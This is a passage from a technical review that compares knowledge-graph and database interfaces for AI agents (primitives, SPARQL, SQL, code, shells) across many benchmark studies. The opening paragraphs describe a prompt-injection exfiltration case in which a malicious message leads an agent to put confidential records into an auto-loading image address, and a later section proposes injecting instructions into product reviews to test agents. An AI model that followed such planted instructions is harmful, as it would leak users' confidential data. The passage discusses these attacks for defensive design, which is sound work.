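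Data can also leak when the user is entitled to see it. An agent working for a manager may read confidential records together with a message from an outsider. A malicious message could induce the model to put some of the records into an image address in its answer. If the application loads images automatically, displaying the answer would send those records to the outsider's server. Limiting the agent to read operations does not prevent this, so the application has to block such addresses or keep untrusted text away from confidential data.

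The SAT-Graph API largely avoids these problems because legislation is public. A company that used the same design for its internal policies, as de Martim suggests, would have to check each reader's access rights in every operation, including searches. A list of matching titles can reveal a planned redundancy programme even if the agent never opens any of the documents.

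## Experiments on knowledge graphs

No study in this section compares primitives with a query language using the same model and knowledge graph, a comparison that de Martim's specification still lacks. Five test systems that write queries, one compares primitives with putting the whole graph in the prompt, and two compare primitives with code. The agents only read data, so "narrow" here means few or weak tools, and the studies provide almost no evidence about limits on authority.

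### Where free queries go wrong

TEXT2SPARQL is an academic challenge in which systems translate questions into SPARQL. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Soru and Oyewale, 2026) tested an agent with six recent models on the challenge's 2025 questions about DBpedia. This free-query agent already had a few primitives, since it had one tool that finds candidate entities for a phrase, one that lists the classes and relations around an entity, and one that runs a draft query.

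The share of queries that matched the reference ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.23 for Qwen 3.5 122B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.21. The challenge's DBpedia task has only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and these differences are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The challenge also scores the parts of each query separately. All six models could write SPARQL but usually named the wrong entities. They scored between 0.66 and 0.84 on operators such as `COUNT` and `DISTINCT` and on the overall form of the query, but only 0.17 to 0.29 on nodes, the entities a query mentions.

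Their scores for relations were also low, and in this test they were identical to the node scores for every model, so the test can't show which of the two caused more trouble. A follow-up separates them. Soru and Oyewale let a language model revise the agent's prompts and code repeatedly, and scored nine versions with DeepSeek v3.2. Four of them show the pattern:

| Version | Nodes | Relations | Inner operators | Outer operators | Overall |
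|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

Version 4 chose the right nodes most often but had the second-lowest overall score and the lowest relation score. To score well, the agent had to find the right entity and also identify which of DBpedia's many overlapping relations the question called for.

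Sometimes no single relation is the right choice. One question is how many unique authors have written science fiction novels. The reference query uses the relation `dbo:literaryGenre` and returns 2,892. Claude's query used `dbp:genre`, which covers a somewhat different set of works, and returned 1,116. A second attempt also required each work to have the type "novel" and returned 0, because DBpedia assigns that type to few works. The reference answer is also wrong. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPARQL-LLM* that the reference query puts `DISTINCT` in the wrong place, so it doesn't count unique authors.

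Smeros and colleagues classified 43 mismatches between their system's queries and the reference queries on the English DBpedia questions. In 22, the system had chosen a different but similar relation or class, such as `dbp:origin` instead of `dbo:origin`. In 11, the reference query was wrong. None of the 43 involved the syntax for sorting and limiting results. A score of about 0.2 on this benchmark therefore partly reflects flaws in the benchmark itself.

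It is also well below what free queries can achieve. In the 2026 edition of the challenge, the better of Soru and Oyewale's two entries got F1 scores of 0.32 to 0.37, where F1 gives partial credit for a partly correct list of results. SPARQL-LLM got 0.72 to 0.85 on the same questions. It works in four steps:

1. Software retrieves up to 20 example questions with their queries, and up to 15 descriptions of classes, for each part of the user's question.
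2. The model writes a complete SPARQL query.
3. A checker compares each pattern in the query with the graph's schema. If the query asks for a relation that the class doesn't have, the checker returns an error message with valid alternatives.
4. The model corrects the query, usually within three rounds, and the system runs it.

The difference in models probably isn't the main reason for the gap between the two systems, since another entry, ARUQULA, scored 0.49 to 0.64 with the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. When Smeros and colleagues removed parts of their system, performance fell most without the examples. Removing the class descriptions lowered performance on a company's private graph but hardly at all on DBpedia, which the models' training had already covered. Removing the checker also hurt performance, so a free-query interface can have a useful automatic checker too, although this one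 can't check whether a valid query answers the question. The system still had difficulty with long queries, with an F1 score of 0.41 on 126 questions about UniProt, a protein database.

*Agentic SPARQL* (Dobriy, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder in another way, by splitting 19 datasets among 118 SPARQL endpoints. An agent had to work out where the data was as well as how to query it. If a user asks how many ships were captured and the records are spread over several endpoints, an agent that queries only some of them may get a plausible number that is too low, with no error message.

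The experiment included 5,814 trials with two models under three conditions. The agent always had the endpoints' addresses and a tool that ran any query. In one condition it also had a one-sentence description of each endpoint, and in another it had a tool that fetched detailed statistics on each endpoint's schema.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses only | 42.1% | 13.1% |
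| One-sentence descriptions | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| Tool for schema statistics | 43.5% | 13.8% |

With GPT-5.2, 97% to 98% of the queries ran successfully, but fewer than half of the final results were right, so most of the failures produced no database error. Dobriy and colleagues set the model's reasoning effort as low as possible, so these results may understate what it can do. Even so, its accuracy was about the same as the 45% that earlier systems had reached on the original, undivided datasets.

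The short descriptions didn't clearly improve accuracy, but they made the agent much more selective about which endpoints it queried. GPT-5.2 sent the query to every endpoint, even when fewer would have been enough, in about 90% of its successful runs without the descriptions and 11% with them.

Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, also had trouble with SPARQL syntax. Between 41.5% and 61.1% of its queries ran. This is the best evidence here for not making a model write SPARQL, but it applies to small models, since GPT-5.2 had almost no trouble with the syntax.

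### Anchoring or a ban on query languages

If models fail mostly because they use the wrong names, the remedy might be anchoring, which a free-query interface can also have. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) report the most striking figure in favour of this in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. They had GPT-4.1 write Cypher queries on PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, genes and symptoms, to help models answer multiple-choice questions from medical exams. At first the model invented entity names, and none of its queries returned anything. They then added a search for the real names, required the model to copy those names exactly, and gave it examples of which way the relations point. After these changes, 82% of the queries returned something.

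The rise from 0% to 82% combines the effects of the name search and the examples, so it doesn't show how much anchoring contributed alone. A query that returns a result may also return the wrong one. Both researchers have addresses at samyama.ai and tested the database samyama-graph, so they may have had an interest in a good result, but they openly reported that the queries didn't help the models answer the exam questions. GPT-4.1 scored 89.3% without the graph and 90.0% with it, and the scores of three other models changed just as little.

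The models had already learned most of the facts in the graph. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru replaced the data with fictional drugs and diseases, the same four models scored 21–23% without the graph, roughly chance, and 99–100% with it. A fixed lookup written in advance, with no language model, also scored 100% in a related test that mixed real and invented facts. This task-specific tool did so well partly because the questions had the form it was built for.

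If a model can answer from memory, a good interface and a bad one will look alike in a comparison. Testing on recent facts may not solve this problem. For 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, the models matched the drug to its disease about 84% of the time without the graph, mostly because drug names contain hints about what the drug does.

Writing the query can be a bigger problem than anchoring entities. *Symbolic Separation* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about the operation of supercomputers. A tool that wrote a single SPARQL query in one attempt answered 42 of 75 questions. In a breakdown of its steps, it extracted the right entities 63.4% of the time but wrote the right query only 46.3% of the time. A newer agent, which also writes SPARQL but divides the work among specialised sub-agents, answered 66.

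These studies support anchoring more than a ban on query languages, provided that anchoring includes relations as well as entities. With primitives, a model wouldn't have to handle the operators and the syntax, which capable models already do well, but it would still have to choose between `dbo:literaryGenre` and `dbp:genre`, because a call such as `get_values(entity, property)` requires the same decision. A primitive interface may encourage the model to look at the available relations before choosing one, but Soru and Oyewale's agent could already do that and still chose badly.

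### GraphWalk

Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026), in *GraphWalk*, tested an interface much closer to what advocates of primitives recommend. The agent gets the graph's schema and four tools:

- `get_node_by_property` finds nodes of one type with a given value.
- `get_all_nearest_neighbors` returns everything directly connected to a node.
- `get_unique_property_values` lists the values that a property takes.
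- `think` records a note and returns it unchanged.

Ghandi and colleagues generated random graphs of up to 100 nodes with meaningless labels such as "Cevaz" and "EPUQOSS" to prevent the models from answering from memory. They wrote 12 question templates and filled in each one for 10 different graphs, giving 120 questions per model. The baseline was the same model with the whole graph in its prompt and no tools.

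With tools, GPT-4.1 answered 35 of the 120 questions correctly, up from 21 without them, and GPT-4o answered 34, up from 18. The difference for GPT-4.1 is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

However, "correct" here means completely correct. All five models that Ghandi and colleagues tested with and without the tools had a lower average F1 with them, and GPT-4.1 fell from 0.48 to 0.43. With tools, the models more often got a question entirely right, but they got less partial credit overall. GPT-4.1 also gave far fewer wrong items with tools, 232 instead of 1,006, which would matter in any application where a false entry does more harm than a missing one.

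Most of GPT-4.1's successes with tools came from easy lookups. Three of the 12 templates account for 27 of its 35 correct answers: finding nodes by a property, finding what is reachable within a few steps of a given node, and finding relationships whose property doesn't have a certain value. It got none of the 20 counting questions right. For a question about how many relationships of one type exist, the researchers' own reference query is a single Cypher statement of this form:

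```cypher
MATCH ()-[r:EPUQOSS]->() RETURN count(r)
```

With GraphWalk's tools, the agent has to visit the nodes and add up the relationships itself, which takes many steps, as the theory of small operation sets predicts. It also had at most 30 rounds of calls to do this. But missing tools can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 got no counts right with the whole graph in its prompt either.

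The advantage of tools was clearest on larger graphs. At 500 nodes, GPT-4.1 answered 32 of 120 questions correctly with tools and 13 without them. The reasoning model o4-mini, which had no tools, fell from 59 correct answers at 100 nodes to 5 at 500, even though the graph still fitted in its prompt. At 150 nodes, however, GPT-4.1 did about equally well with tools (34) and without them (35). The larger graphs also had more types and properties, so size wasn't the only thing that changed.

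A separate test with small mazes showed a larger difference. GPT-4.1 found a path through all 10 mazes with tools and through only 1 without. But the tools handled part of the task. Unlike the no-tool version, the tool version gave the agent each cell's distance from the goal and used a function to assemble the final path from the cells the agent had visited.

GraphWalk is good evidence that an agent should look things up in a graph instead of reading all of it, though few people would now propose reading a large graph in full. The study didn't test query writing. Ghandi and colleagues argue that generated queries are brittle and that models often can't recover from errors in them, but they could have checked this. Their graphs were in a Neo4j database and each tool already ran a Cypher query, so they could have given GPT-4.1 the schema and let it write Cypher. It would almost certainly have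 scored above zero on the counting questions.

The seven models are also old, all dating from 2025 or earlier. Ghandi and colleagues tested the two reasoning models only without tools, and one of them, o4-mini, still had the best result of the experiment, with 59 correct answers at 100 nodes. The study therefore doesn't show how well a strong reasoning model would do with GraphWalk's tools.

### Primitives against code

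*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (Bai, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the most informative comparison, run with a current model, GPT-6-Luna. It used STaRK, a benchmark with graphs of Amazon products, academic papers and biomedical data. The benchmark's questions combine relations with text, such as a request for papers on a given topic by people at a given university. The agent returns a ranked list of up to 20 candidates.

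The experiment has a two-by-two design. The first factor is how the agent accesses the graph. It either calls four predefined tools (which search the text, fetch a node, show the schema and list a node's neighbours) or reads the complete graph as text files. The second factor is whether the agent may write Python. An agent with tools and Python calls the tools from inside its programs. An agent with files but no Python has only shell commands for searching and sorting text. Vercel's shell-only agent, which a later section covers, is similar.

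Bai and colleagues kept the model, the limits on time and turns, and most of the prompt the same. The measure is how often the top answer was correct on 710 questions:

| | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined tools | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Complete files | 68.3% | 75.2% |

The agent with the most freedom, which had files and Python, narrowly did best. It answered 534 questions correctly, compared with 527 for tools with Python, 517 for tools alone, and 485 for the shell alone.

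It is easy to check how much of this could be chance. For a score of about 75% on 710 questions, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 710) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. For the difference between two such scores, it would be about 2.3 points if the variants had answered separate sets of questions. They all answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. For example, if exactly one of two variants was right on 15% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points. On either calculation, the 1.0-point gap between files with Python and tools with Python could easily be noise, and the 2.4-point gap to tools alone is suggestive at best. Each variant also had only one full run, so the figures don't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment.

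The shell-only result is much more solid. Adding Python raised accuracy by 6.9 points for the shell-only agent, which worked with files, compared with 1.4 points for the agent that already had predefined tools. Good predefined tools provided most of the benefit that Python gave the shell-only agent. They returned short entries with names and types, while the shell-only agent often printed entire records, including every customer review of a product.

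Recall, the share of all correct answers that appeared among the agent's candidates, was slightly higher with tools alone (79.5%) than with files and Python (78.0%). However, the agent ranked correct answers first less often with tools alone. Using tools alone also cost less, at $0.0033 per question compared with $0.0050.

Changing the model made a bigger difference than any choice between tools and Python. The agent with files and Python reached 83.1% on the same questions with the stronger GPT-6-Astra, about 8 points more than with GPT-6-Luna. Bai and colleagues didn't run the tool variants with GPT-6-Astra, so the gap between interfaces might change with a better model.

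Another variant tested how committing to a program early affects accuracy. The agent had the files and the shell but could run Python only once per question. Accuracy was 69.0%, barely better than with no Python at all. This restriction is milder than CaMeL's fixed plans, since the agent could still search the files before and after running its program, but it lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. Most of the benefit of code came from running a program, looking at the output and writing a better one, so a safety rule that forbids this would remove most of the reason for allowing code.

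### Twenty neighbours at a time

The tool that lists neighbours never returned more than 20, and this limit also affects the comparison between primitives and code. One question asks for papers on data quality by researchers at the University of the Balearic Islands. The graph links the university to 66 authors, who wrote 236 papers, and only one of those papers has the topic "Data quality". The agent with tools alone asked for the university's authors and got 20 of the 66. It then checked the papers of only a few people and didn't find the right one in 38 calls, although two of the 20 authors it saw had worked on that paper.

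The agent with files and Python followed the relations in bulk. In simplified form, its program did this:

```python
authors = {a for a, i in affiliations if i == university}   # 66
papers  = {p for a, p in authorship if a in authors}        # 236
answer  = papers & {p for p, t in topics if t == data_quality}  # 1
```

Primitives don't need a limit of 20. A designer could return results in pages, as Triple Pattern Fragments do, let a lookup accept a list of identifiers, or add a primitive that finds the nodes two lists have in common. With such changes, the agent could have solved this problem in a few calls without writing any code. The experiment therefore tests only one set of tools, and some of those tools' disadvantage probably comes from the limit.

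But the cap can't fully explain this failure either, since the agent that called the same tools from Python ranked the right paper first. Across the 710 questions, that agent averaged 45 tool calls per question in about 7 commands, while the agent without Python averaged 18 calls. Code made many small lookups practical, which partly compensated for the limit on each one.

The gap between interfaces was larger on questions of this sort. On the 100 questions for which both tool-using agents listed neighbours at least ten times, files with Python led tools alone by 9.0 points and tools with Python by 6.0. On the other 610 questions, the leads were 1.3 and 0.2 points. This pattern is consistent with primitives being adequate for short searches but a burden in long ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, though, because Bai and colleagues selected the 100 questions by how many calls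 the tool-using agents made. An agent that can't find the answer makes many calls, so the selection favours questions on which those agents did badly.

In another of their examples, a user wants genes that are expressed in the pericardium, the sac around the heart, but not in the thalamus. The graph records 13 genes as present in the pericardium. Of these, it records nine as present in the thalamus and one, ADH1B, as absent from it. It has no record of either kind for the other three. The agent with tools alone searched three nodes for recorded absences, but not the one node that had the ADH1B record, and found nothing. It then tested the genes one by one, treated "no record of presence" as "absent", and returned four genes, with ADH1B third. The agent with Python compared the 13 genes with seven parts of the thalamus in a single program, found the explicit record of absence, and put ADH1B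 first.

Both agents could read the same data and the primitives returned no false results, but the agent with tools queried the wrong node and then had to guess what an empty result meant. Payne and colleagues' declarations of completeness address this problem. Writing a query or a program doesn't remove it, but makes it easier to check every plausible node.

### Calling primitives from code

Developers can combine primitives with code. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) gave agents 13 functions for exploring a frozen copy of Wikidata with about 48 million entities. In one condition, the model called the functions directly, and every result went into its conversation. In the other, it called them from Python, kept the results in variables, and could pass selected pieces to another model call for interpretation.

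Half of the 100 test questions concern a single entity. The rest describe their answer through several unnamed entities. A simplified example would ask which race was part of the 1986 Formula One championship and took place on a street circuit, without naming Monaco. Software checked that the conditions behind each of these questions fit exactly one entity in the graph, and that each condition was necessary when it was added.

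| Model | Questions | Direct calls | Calls from Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | Several steps | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Single entity | 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Several steps | 20 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Single entity | 40 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The total gains of 12 and 14 points were measured on only 100 questions, so each is about twice its standard error. They are much larger than the 1.4 points that Python added to Bai and colleagues' tools. One likely reason for the difference is that a single step from a well-connected Wikidata entity can return thousands of neighbours, and a model that has to read them all may lose track of the relevant ones. The cap of 20 neighbours in the other experiment hid data from the agent, but it also kept the conversation short.

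Chenene and colleagues can't say which part of their system helped, because the Python condition changed several things at once and also allowed a different number of graph calls. Even so, the results suggest that having the model keep track of every intermediate result itself weakens a primitive interface more than the primitives do.

This combination keeps part of the safety case for primitives. Every request to the graph still passes through one of 13 documented functions, so software can log it, check its arguments and refuse it. But the Python code between these calls needs a sandbox, and a mistake in that code can make an answer wrong even if every logged call was correct.

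### Silent errors, attacks and reviewers

All these studies score final answers, and some also count invalid queries or wasted calls. None reports how often an agent was wrong without any sign of it, although the argument for primitives depends heavily on that figure. From the available numbers, it seems to be high for every interface. In Bai and colleagues' full run of 7,108 questions, the agent with files and GPT-6-Luna gave a wrong top answer 28.5% of the time, and only about 1% of those failures were blank or malformed. In the rest, the user would have seen an ordinary list. In just over half of the failures, a correct answer appeared further down the list, but the output had no field where the agent could indicate doubt.

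Code can also fail silently. In the search for the Balearic paper, the agent's first program compared identifiers without removing the invisible character at the end of each line, so nothing matched, but the program finished without an error. The agent noticed the odd output, inspected the file and fixed the mistake. If the program had printed a plausible partial list, the agent might well have accepted it.

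Small lookups make some problems easier to detect. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) describes an interface to the knowledge graph Freebase with four functions, which list an entity's relations or the entities at the other end of a relation, in either direction. Software can classify every response as successful, empty or off-schema, and so judge each step of a search separately. But a response counts as successful if it returns anything, so an agent that looked up the director of the wrong film called *Mother* would have every step classified as successful.

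None of the studies tests the interfaces under attack either. STaRK would be a good place to start, because its Amazon records contain reviews written by the public. A researcher could add a review containing instructions for the agent and run all four of Bai and colleagues' variants on it. The four predefined tools can only read the graph, so the worst result with them would be a wrong or manipulated answer. An agent with a shell could do much more, which is why Bai and colleagues ran theirs in a sandbox with read-only graph files and no network access for its commands. These limits on the agent's authority would probably prevent most of the damage, even though the agent can write any program.

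Nobody asked people to review the agents' work. Ghandi and colleagues describe each GraphWalk call as a verifiable step in a transparent record. That is true of each call, but GPT-4.1 made about 21 calls per question. For the Balearic question, a reviewer of the tools-only agent would have 38 simple calls to read, and the important clue is a remark in the sixth that only 20 of 66 results are shown. A reviewer of the other agent would have fewer steps to read but would need to know Python well enough to notice the stray line ending. It isn't clear which reviewer would find the mistake sooner, or whether either would find it.

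## Experiments on business databases and software services

Most companies keep their data in relational databases or behind the APIs of software services, where agents often change records as well as read them. In experiments on these systems, agents usually did best with tools whose queries a developer had composed in advance, or with queries and code written by a capable model. They rarely did best with small lookups that they had to combine themselves. Most of the experiments vary the number of tools or what each tool can do, and the BridgeScope experiment also varies the agent's authority.

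### A developer composes the query

With a generic `execute_sql` tool, Bogliolo argues, descriptions of a large company's tables can fill much of the model's context. The model also has to reconstruct business rules that the tables don't state. In Sakila, a sample database for a film rental shop, a model looking for overdue films may search only for films that are still out:

```sql
-- the shortcut: the customer still has the film
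WHERE rental.return_date IS NULL

-- the rule: the customer still has it, and the due date has passed
WHERE rental.return_date IS NULL
  AND rental.rental_date + film.rental_duration * INTERVAL '1 day' < now()
```

A task-specific tool has the rule built in, whereas with a primitive interface the agent would have to combine lookups for customers, rentals and films and apply the rule itself.

Bogliolo tested three interfaces to Sakila on 17 customer service tasks, such as recommending two popular science fiction films that a customer hasn't rented yet. The first interface had a single SQL tool, with the definitions of the six relevant tables in the prompt. The second had five task-specific tools, including `customer_account_summary` and `recommend_films`. The third had four thin lookups, such as `search_customer` and `get_customer_rentals`, with minimal descriptions. Four small models, with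 3 to 8 billion parameters, attempted each task three times with each interface. A run's score is the share of automatic checks it passed.

| Interface | Mean score | Fully correct runs | Seconds per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SQL | 0.666 | 33% | 51.9 |
| Task-specific tools | 0.939 | 85% | 5.2 |
| Thin lookups | 0.605 | 31% | 20.7 |

Llama 3.2, one of the two smallest models, gained the most, improving from 0.583 with SQL to 0.929 with task-specific tools. The best model reached only 0.750 with SQL. Bogliolo calls this effect "Model Demotion", meaning that a better interface lets a company use a cheaper model.

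These figures exaggerate how well task-specific tools would do in practice, because Bogliolo developed the tools and the scoring rules on the same 17 tasks, while a real agent will also get questions that nobody foresaw. Bogliolo's rule of thumb is that a curated set can handle about 95% of requests, but the experiment doesn't test this. Some SQL scores also look odd. On four of the recommendation tasks, raw SQL averaged exactly 0.500 across all the models, which suggests that the same check failed every time rather than that the models made scattered mistakes.

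The thin lookups matter more for the argument about primitives because they were the only tools in the test that the agent had to combine. They did slightly worse than SQL overall and much worse on some tasks. When the user asked whether a customer had overdue films, the models scored 0.334 with the lookups and 0.861 with SQL, probably because the database can compare dates in a SQL query, whereas a model using the lookups has to compare them by reading.

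But Bogliolo deliberately made this set shallow, to show what a developer might produce in a hurry. De Martim's primitives have precise definitions and return the data that the next call needs. The most capable of the four models tested, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also did slightly better with the lookups than with SQL, getting 30 of 51 runs fully right instead of 24. The experiment is good evidence against badly designed small tools but much weaker evidence about good ones. It provides almost no evidence about current frontier models, which write far better SQL than the four tested.

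### Names that the tool resolves itself

Pan and Hou redesigned the interface of a work-order system that businesses with many branches use to manage maintenance, training and other tasks. An ordinary API expects exact identifiers, such as `store_id: "550e8400-..."`, and a model that doesn't have one may invent it. The redesigned tools accept descriptions such as "downtown branch" and find the identifier themselves. A request to create a maintenance ticket can go through six steps:

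1. **Search.** The tool looks for branches that match "downtown branch" and scores each one.
2. **Resolve.** If no match is clear enough, the tool returns the candidates and asks the agent to choose.
3. **Preview.** The tool shows what it would change, such as the new ticket and the employee who would get it.
4. **Execute.** The tool creates the ticket.
5. **Verify.** The tool reads the ticket back and compares it with the request.
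6. **Recover.** If something goes wrong, the tool returns the cause, possible alternatives and a suggested next step.

Only 5 of the system's 85 tools support all six steps, while 38 only search. Pan and Hou gave 50 tasks to an agent based on MiniMax-M2.7, once with the old API and once with the new tools, and two people judged the results:

| Over 50 tasks | Old API | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 (64%) | 44 (88%) |
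| Invented-identifier errors | 14 | 2 |
| Errors the agent recovered from | 2 of 16 | 8 of 11 |
| Tasks that needed human help | 11 | 3 |
| Calls per task | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Seconds per task | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Tokens per task | 1,840 | 2,520 |

The 24-point gain is almost three times its standard error if the two sets of runs were independent, so it probably isn't due to chance. Its cause is much less clear, because the new tools accepted names, offered candidates, previewed changes, suggested next actions and explained errors, and the test introduced all these features at once. Adding one good search tool to the old API might have prevented most of the invented identifiers. Pan and Hou also built the system they tested, and they used only one model. They argue that stronger models would have the same problem with exact identifiers, but didn't test any.

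The paper also gives contradictory figures for token use and time. The table above shows that the new tools used 680 more tokens per task and took 1.5 seconds longer. A later table in the paper reports a saving of 680 tokens and 1.3 seconds per task. The paper calculates this time saving by counting the 1.5 seconds as extra time for each tool call, then subtracting 2.8 seconds for retries that the agent no longer needs. But the original averages cover whole tasks, so they already include any retries. The first table is more believable, and it shows that the better results took more tokens and time.

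This result supports careful anchoring, though the anchoring happens inside the tool. It is not evidence for a small or weak set of tools, because 85 tools is more than four times OpenAI's suggested limit, and a tool that resolves "the morning shift manager" does more in one call than a lookup by identifier.

De Martim's `resolveItemReference` returns ranked candidates, and the agent or the user chooses among them. Pan and Hou's tools return candidates only when no match scores above a threshold. If two downtown branches score 0.96 and 0.95 and the threshold is 0.9, the published algorithm automatically selects the higher-scoring one. The agent then has a real identifier for what may be the wrong branch. An invented identifier usually causes a visible error because the database has no such record, but a wrongly resolved name doesn't. So some of the 12 errors that disappeared could in principle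 have become silent ones, although the judges should have caught any that ruined a task.

The preview can reveal such a mistake before it does harm. In one example, the response shows that the tool matched "downtown branch" to Downtown Branch with a score of 0.95. It doesn't show the second-best match, so a reviewer can't tell whether the choice was close. The protocol also makes the preview optional, and 22 of the 85 tools skip it. The paper lists the tool that creates tickets among these 22, but its worked example of that tool includes a preview.

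Pan and Hou found that tools reporting confidence above 0.8 succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 48% for those below 0.6. These scores are useful for deciding when to ask a person, but a 9% failure rate for tools scoring above 0.8 is too high for unchecked changes.

### SQL, a shell and file tools on the same data

Coding agents are very good at using a command line, and some developers have concluded that a shell and a folder of files are all any agent needs. Vercel, a web hosting company that has promoted this idea, invited Ankur Goyal of Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, to test it. In the test, described in *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026), agents answered questions about GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). The easiest questions required a count, such as the number of open issues that mention "security". Harder ones required finding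 issues in which one person reported a bug and another later claimed to fix it.

All of Goyal's agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One wrote SQL for a database, another ran shell commands on the same data stored in about 68,000 files, and a third had only basic tools for searching and reading those files.

| Interface | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 s |
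| Shell | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 s |
| File tools | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 s |

The basic file tools did better than the shell, even though a shell can do everything they can. The shell agent wrote very elaborate commands, but they didn't lead to better answers.

However, these were only the initial results, and the test had several faults. Vercel's simulated shell checked files so slowly that some commands timed out after ten seconds. The shell agent didn't know how the files were organised, and telling it helped somewhat. A loading error made some results off by one. When Goyal and Vercel's staff checked the failures by hand, they found that five questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, and that the scorer had sometimes rejected correct results from the shell agent.

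Goyal doesn't give the new accuracies in the text but reports that the gap narrowed considerably after the corrections, so the original 52.7% is a poor estimate of what a shell can do. SQL probably keeps some advantage, because a database is designed for counting and joining, and a shell agent has to write a program for each.

The most reliable agent had both the shell and a SQL database. It often answered a question in SQL and then searched the files to check the result. It was consistently right but used about twice as many tokens as the SQL-only agent, which occasionally made mistakes in later runs. Here, the additional tools made the agent easier to trust because it could reach the same answer in a second way. An agent limited to one set of operations could repeat a lookup but could not check the result against an independent source.

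None of the three interfaces was a set of primitives in de Martim's sense. The file tools were weak, but they searched text and had no operations specific to issues, authors or dates. A fairer test of primitives would have included operations such as `get_issue` and `list_pull_requests_for_issue`.

### Dividing database access into smaller tools

Many database products give agents small tools for exploring the data but still let the model write the final query. *Sophrosyne* (Jivrajani, Alagappan and Ganesan, 2026) classified the interfaces of 12 database services. Two return the whole schema (the description of all tables and columns) in one response. The other ten let the agent list the tables and then inspect them one at a time.

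Jivrajani and colleagues gave agents tools of the second kind and 157 questions from a text-to-SQL benchmark. The agents inspected up to 65% more tables than the reference queries used, and some of their failed queries included tables unrelated to the question. More reasoning effort made little difference.

Sophrosyne tries to moderate this exploration. When the agent asks for the list of tables, the server adds a note naming the ones that are probably irrelevant. To produce the note, a cheap model guesses which column names the question involves, a search finds the tables with similar columns, and the server marks all other tables as irrelevant. The researchers also tried perfect notes, which they derived from the reference answers:

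| Model | No notes | Sophrosyne | Perfect notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.6% | 39.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.4% | 42.7% | 45.9% |

Sophrosyne's gains on the 157 questions were three, six and two extra correct answers. All three are improvements, but each could easily be noise. Even perfect notes added at most 11 correct answers, so most of the failures had other causes. The real notes can also mislead the agent, because the search missed about 17.5% of the tables that the reference queries needed.

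The paper argues that inspecting tables one at a time saves tokens but makes agents less accurate. It supports the claim about tokens with an estimate that returning the whole schema uses up to 5.7 times as many schema tokens as necessary, while the small tools use up to twice as many as necessary. It doesn't test the claim about accuracy, since no agent in the accuracy comparison received the whole schema.

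Discouraging a model from exploring a database can also cause errors. Willison had Claude Fable 5 look for improvements to Datasette Agent, which answers questions by writing read-only SQL. Datasette Agent's instructions told its model not to inspect a table if it already had the information. But the prompt listed only table names, so the small models in the test guessed column names such as `first_name`, got errors and tried again. A few unnecessary inspections are probably less wasteful than these failed queries, and they can't change any data.

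*BridgeScope* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also divides the execution of SQL, replacing `execute_sql` with a separate tool for each type of action, such as `select`, `insert` and `update`. The model still writes the SQL, and `select` accepts any read-only query. The server offers a tool only if the user's database account may perform that action on at least one object, and it marks each table in the schema with what the user may do to it. It checks the user's rights again before running a query.

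Weng and colleagues compared a server that splits the SQL tool with a standard server that has one tool for the schema and one for SQL, using 150 tasks that read data and 150 that change it. The two designs were about equally accurate with both GPT-4o and Claude 4, so splitting the tool neither hurt nor improved the models' queries.

The split helped most when the user lacked the necessary permission. With BridgeScope, when a user with read-only access asked for a change, Claude 4 could see it had only a `select` tool and stopped after an average of 2,194 tokens. With the standard server, it used 12,109 before giving up. The database would have refused the change in either case, so the benefit was mainly a quicker refusal. Weng and colleagues also report that BridgeScope blocked every unauthorised operation they tried, but they don't say how many they tried or compare the result with the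 database's own access control.

BridgeScope also has tools for transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. A shop that records the day's sales and refunds together would want a transaction in case recording the refunds fails after the sales have gone through. Agents with BridgeScope nearly always started a transaction when they should have, while agents with the standard server rarely did. Having separate tools probably made the models less likely to overlook transactions, but BridgeScope also comes with a special prompt on handling databases, which may explain part of the difference.

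Its last component, a proxy, passes one tool's output to another without sending the data through the model. On 30 tasks that involved training statistical models on a table of 20,000 rows, agents with the proxy completed all of them, and agents without it completed none because the table was too large for their context. The Wikidata agents that kept results in Python variables benefited in much the same way.

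### The number of tools

Agents choose tools less accurately when they have hundreds to choose from. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model given every tool picked the right one 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% of the time with 640. Giving the model only a short list of likely tools for each request worked better. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites an earlier test with 49 to 741 tools in which performance fell by 7% to 85%.

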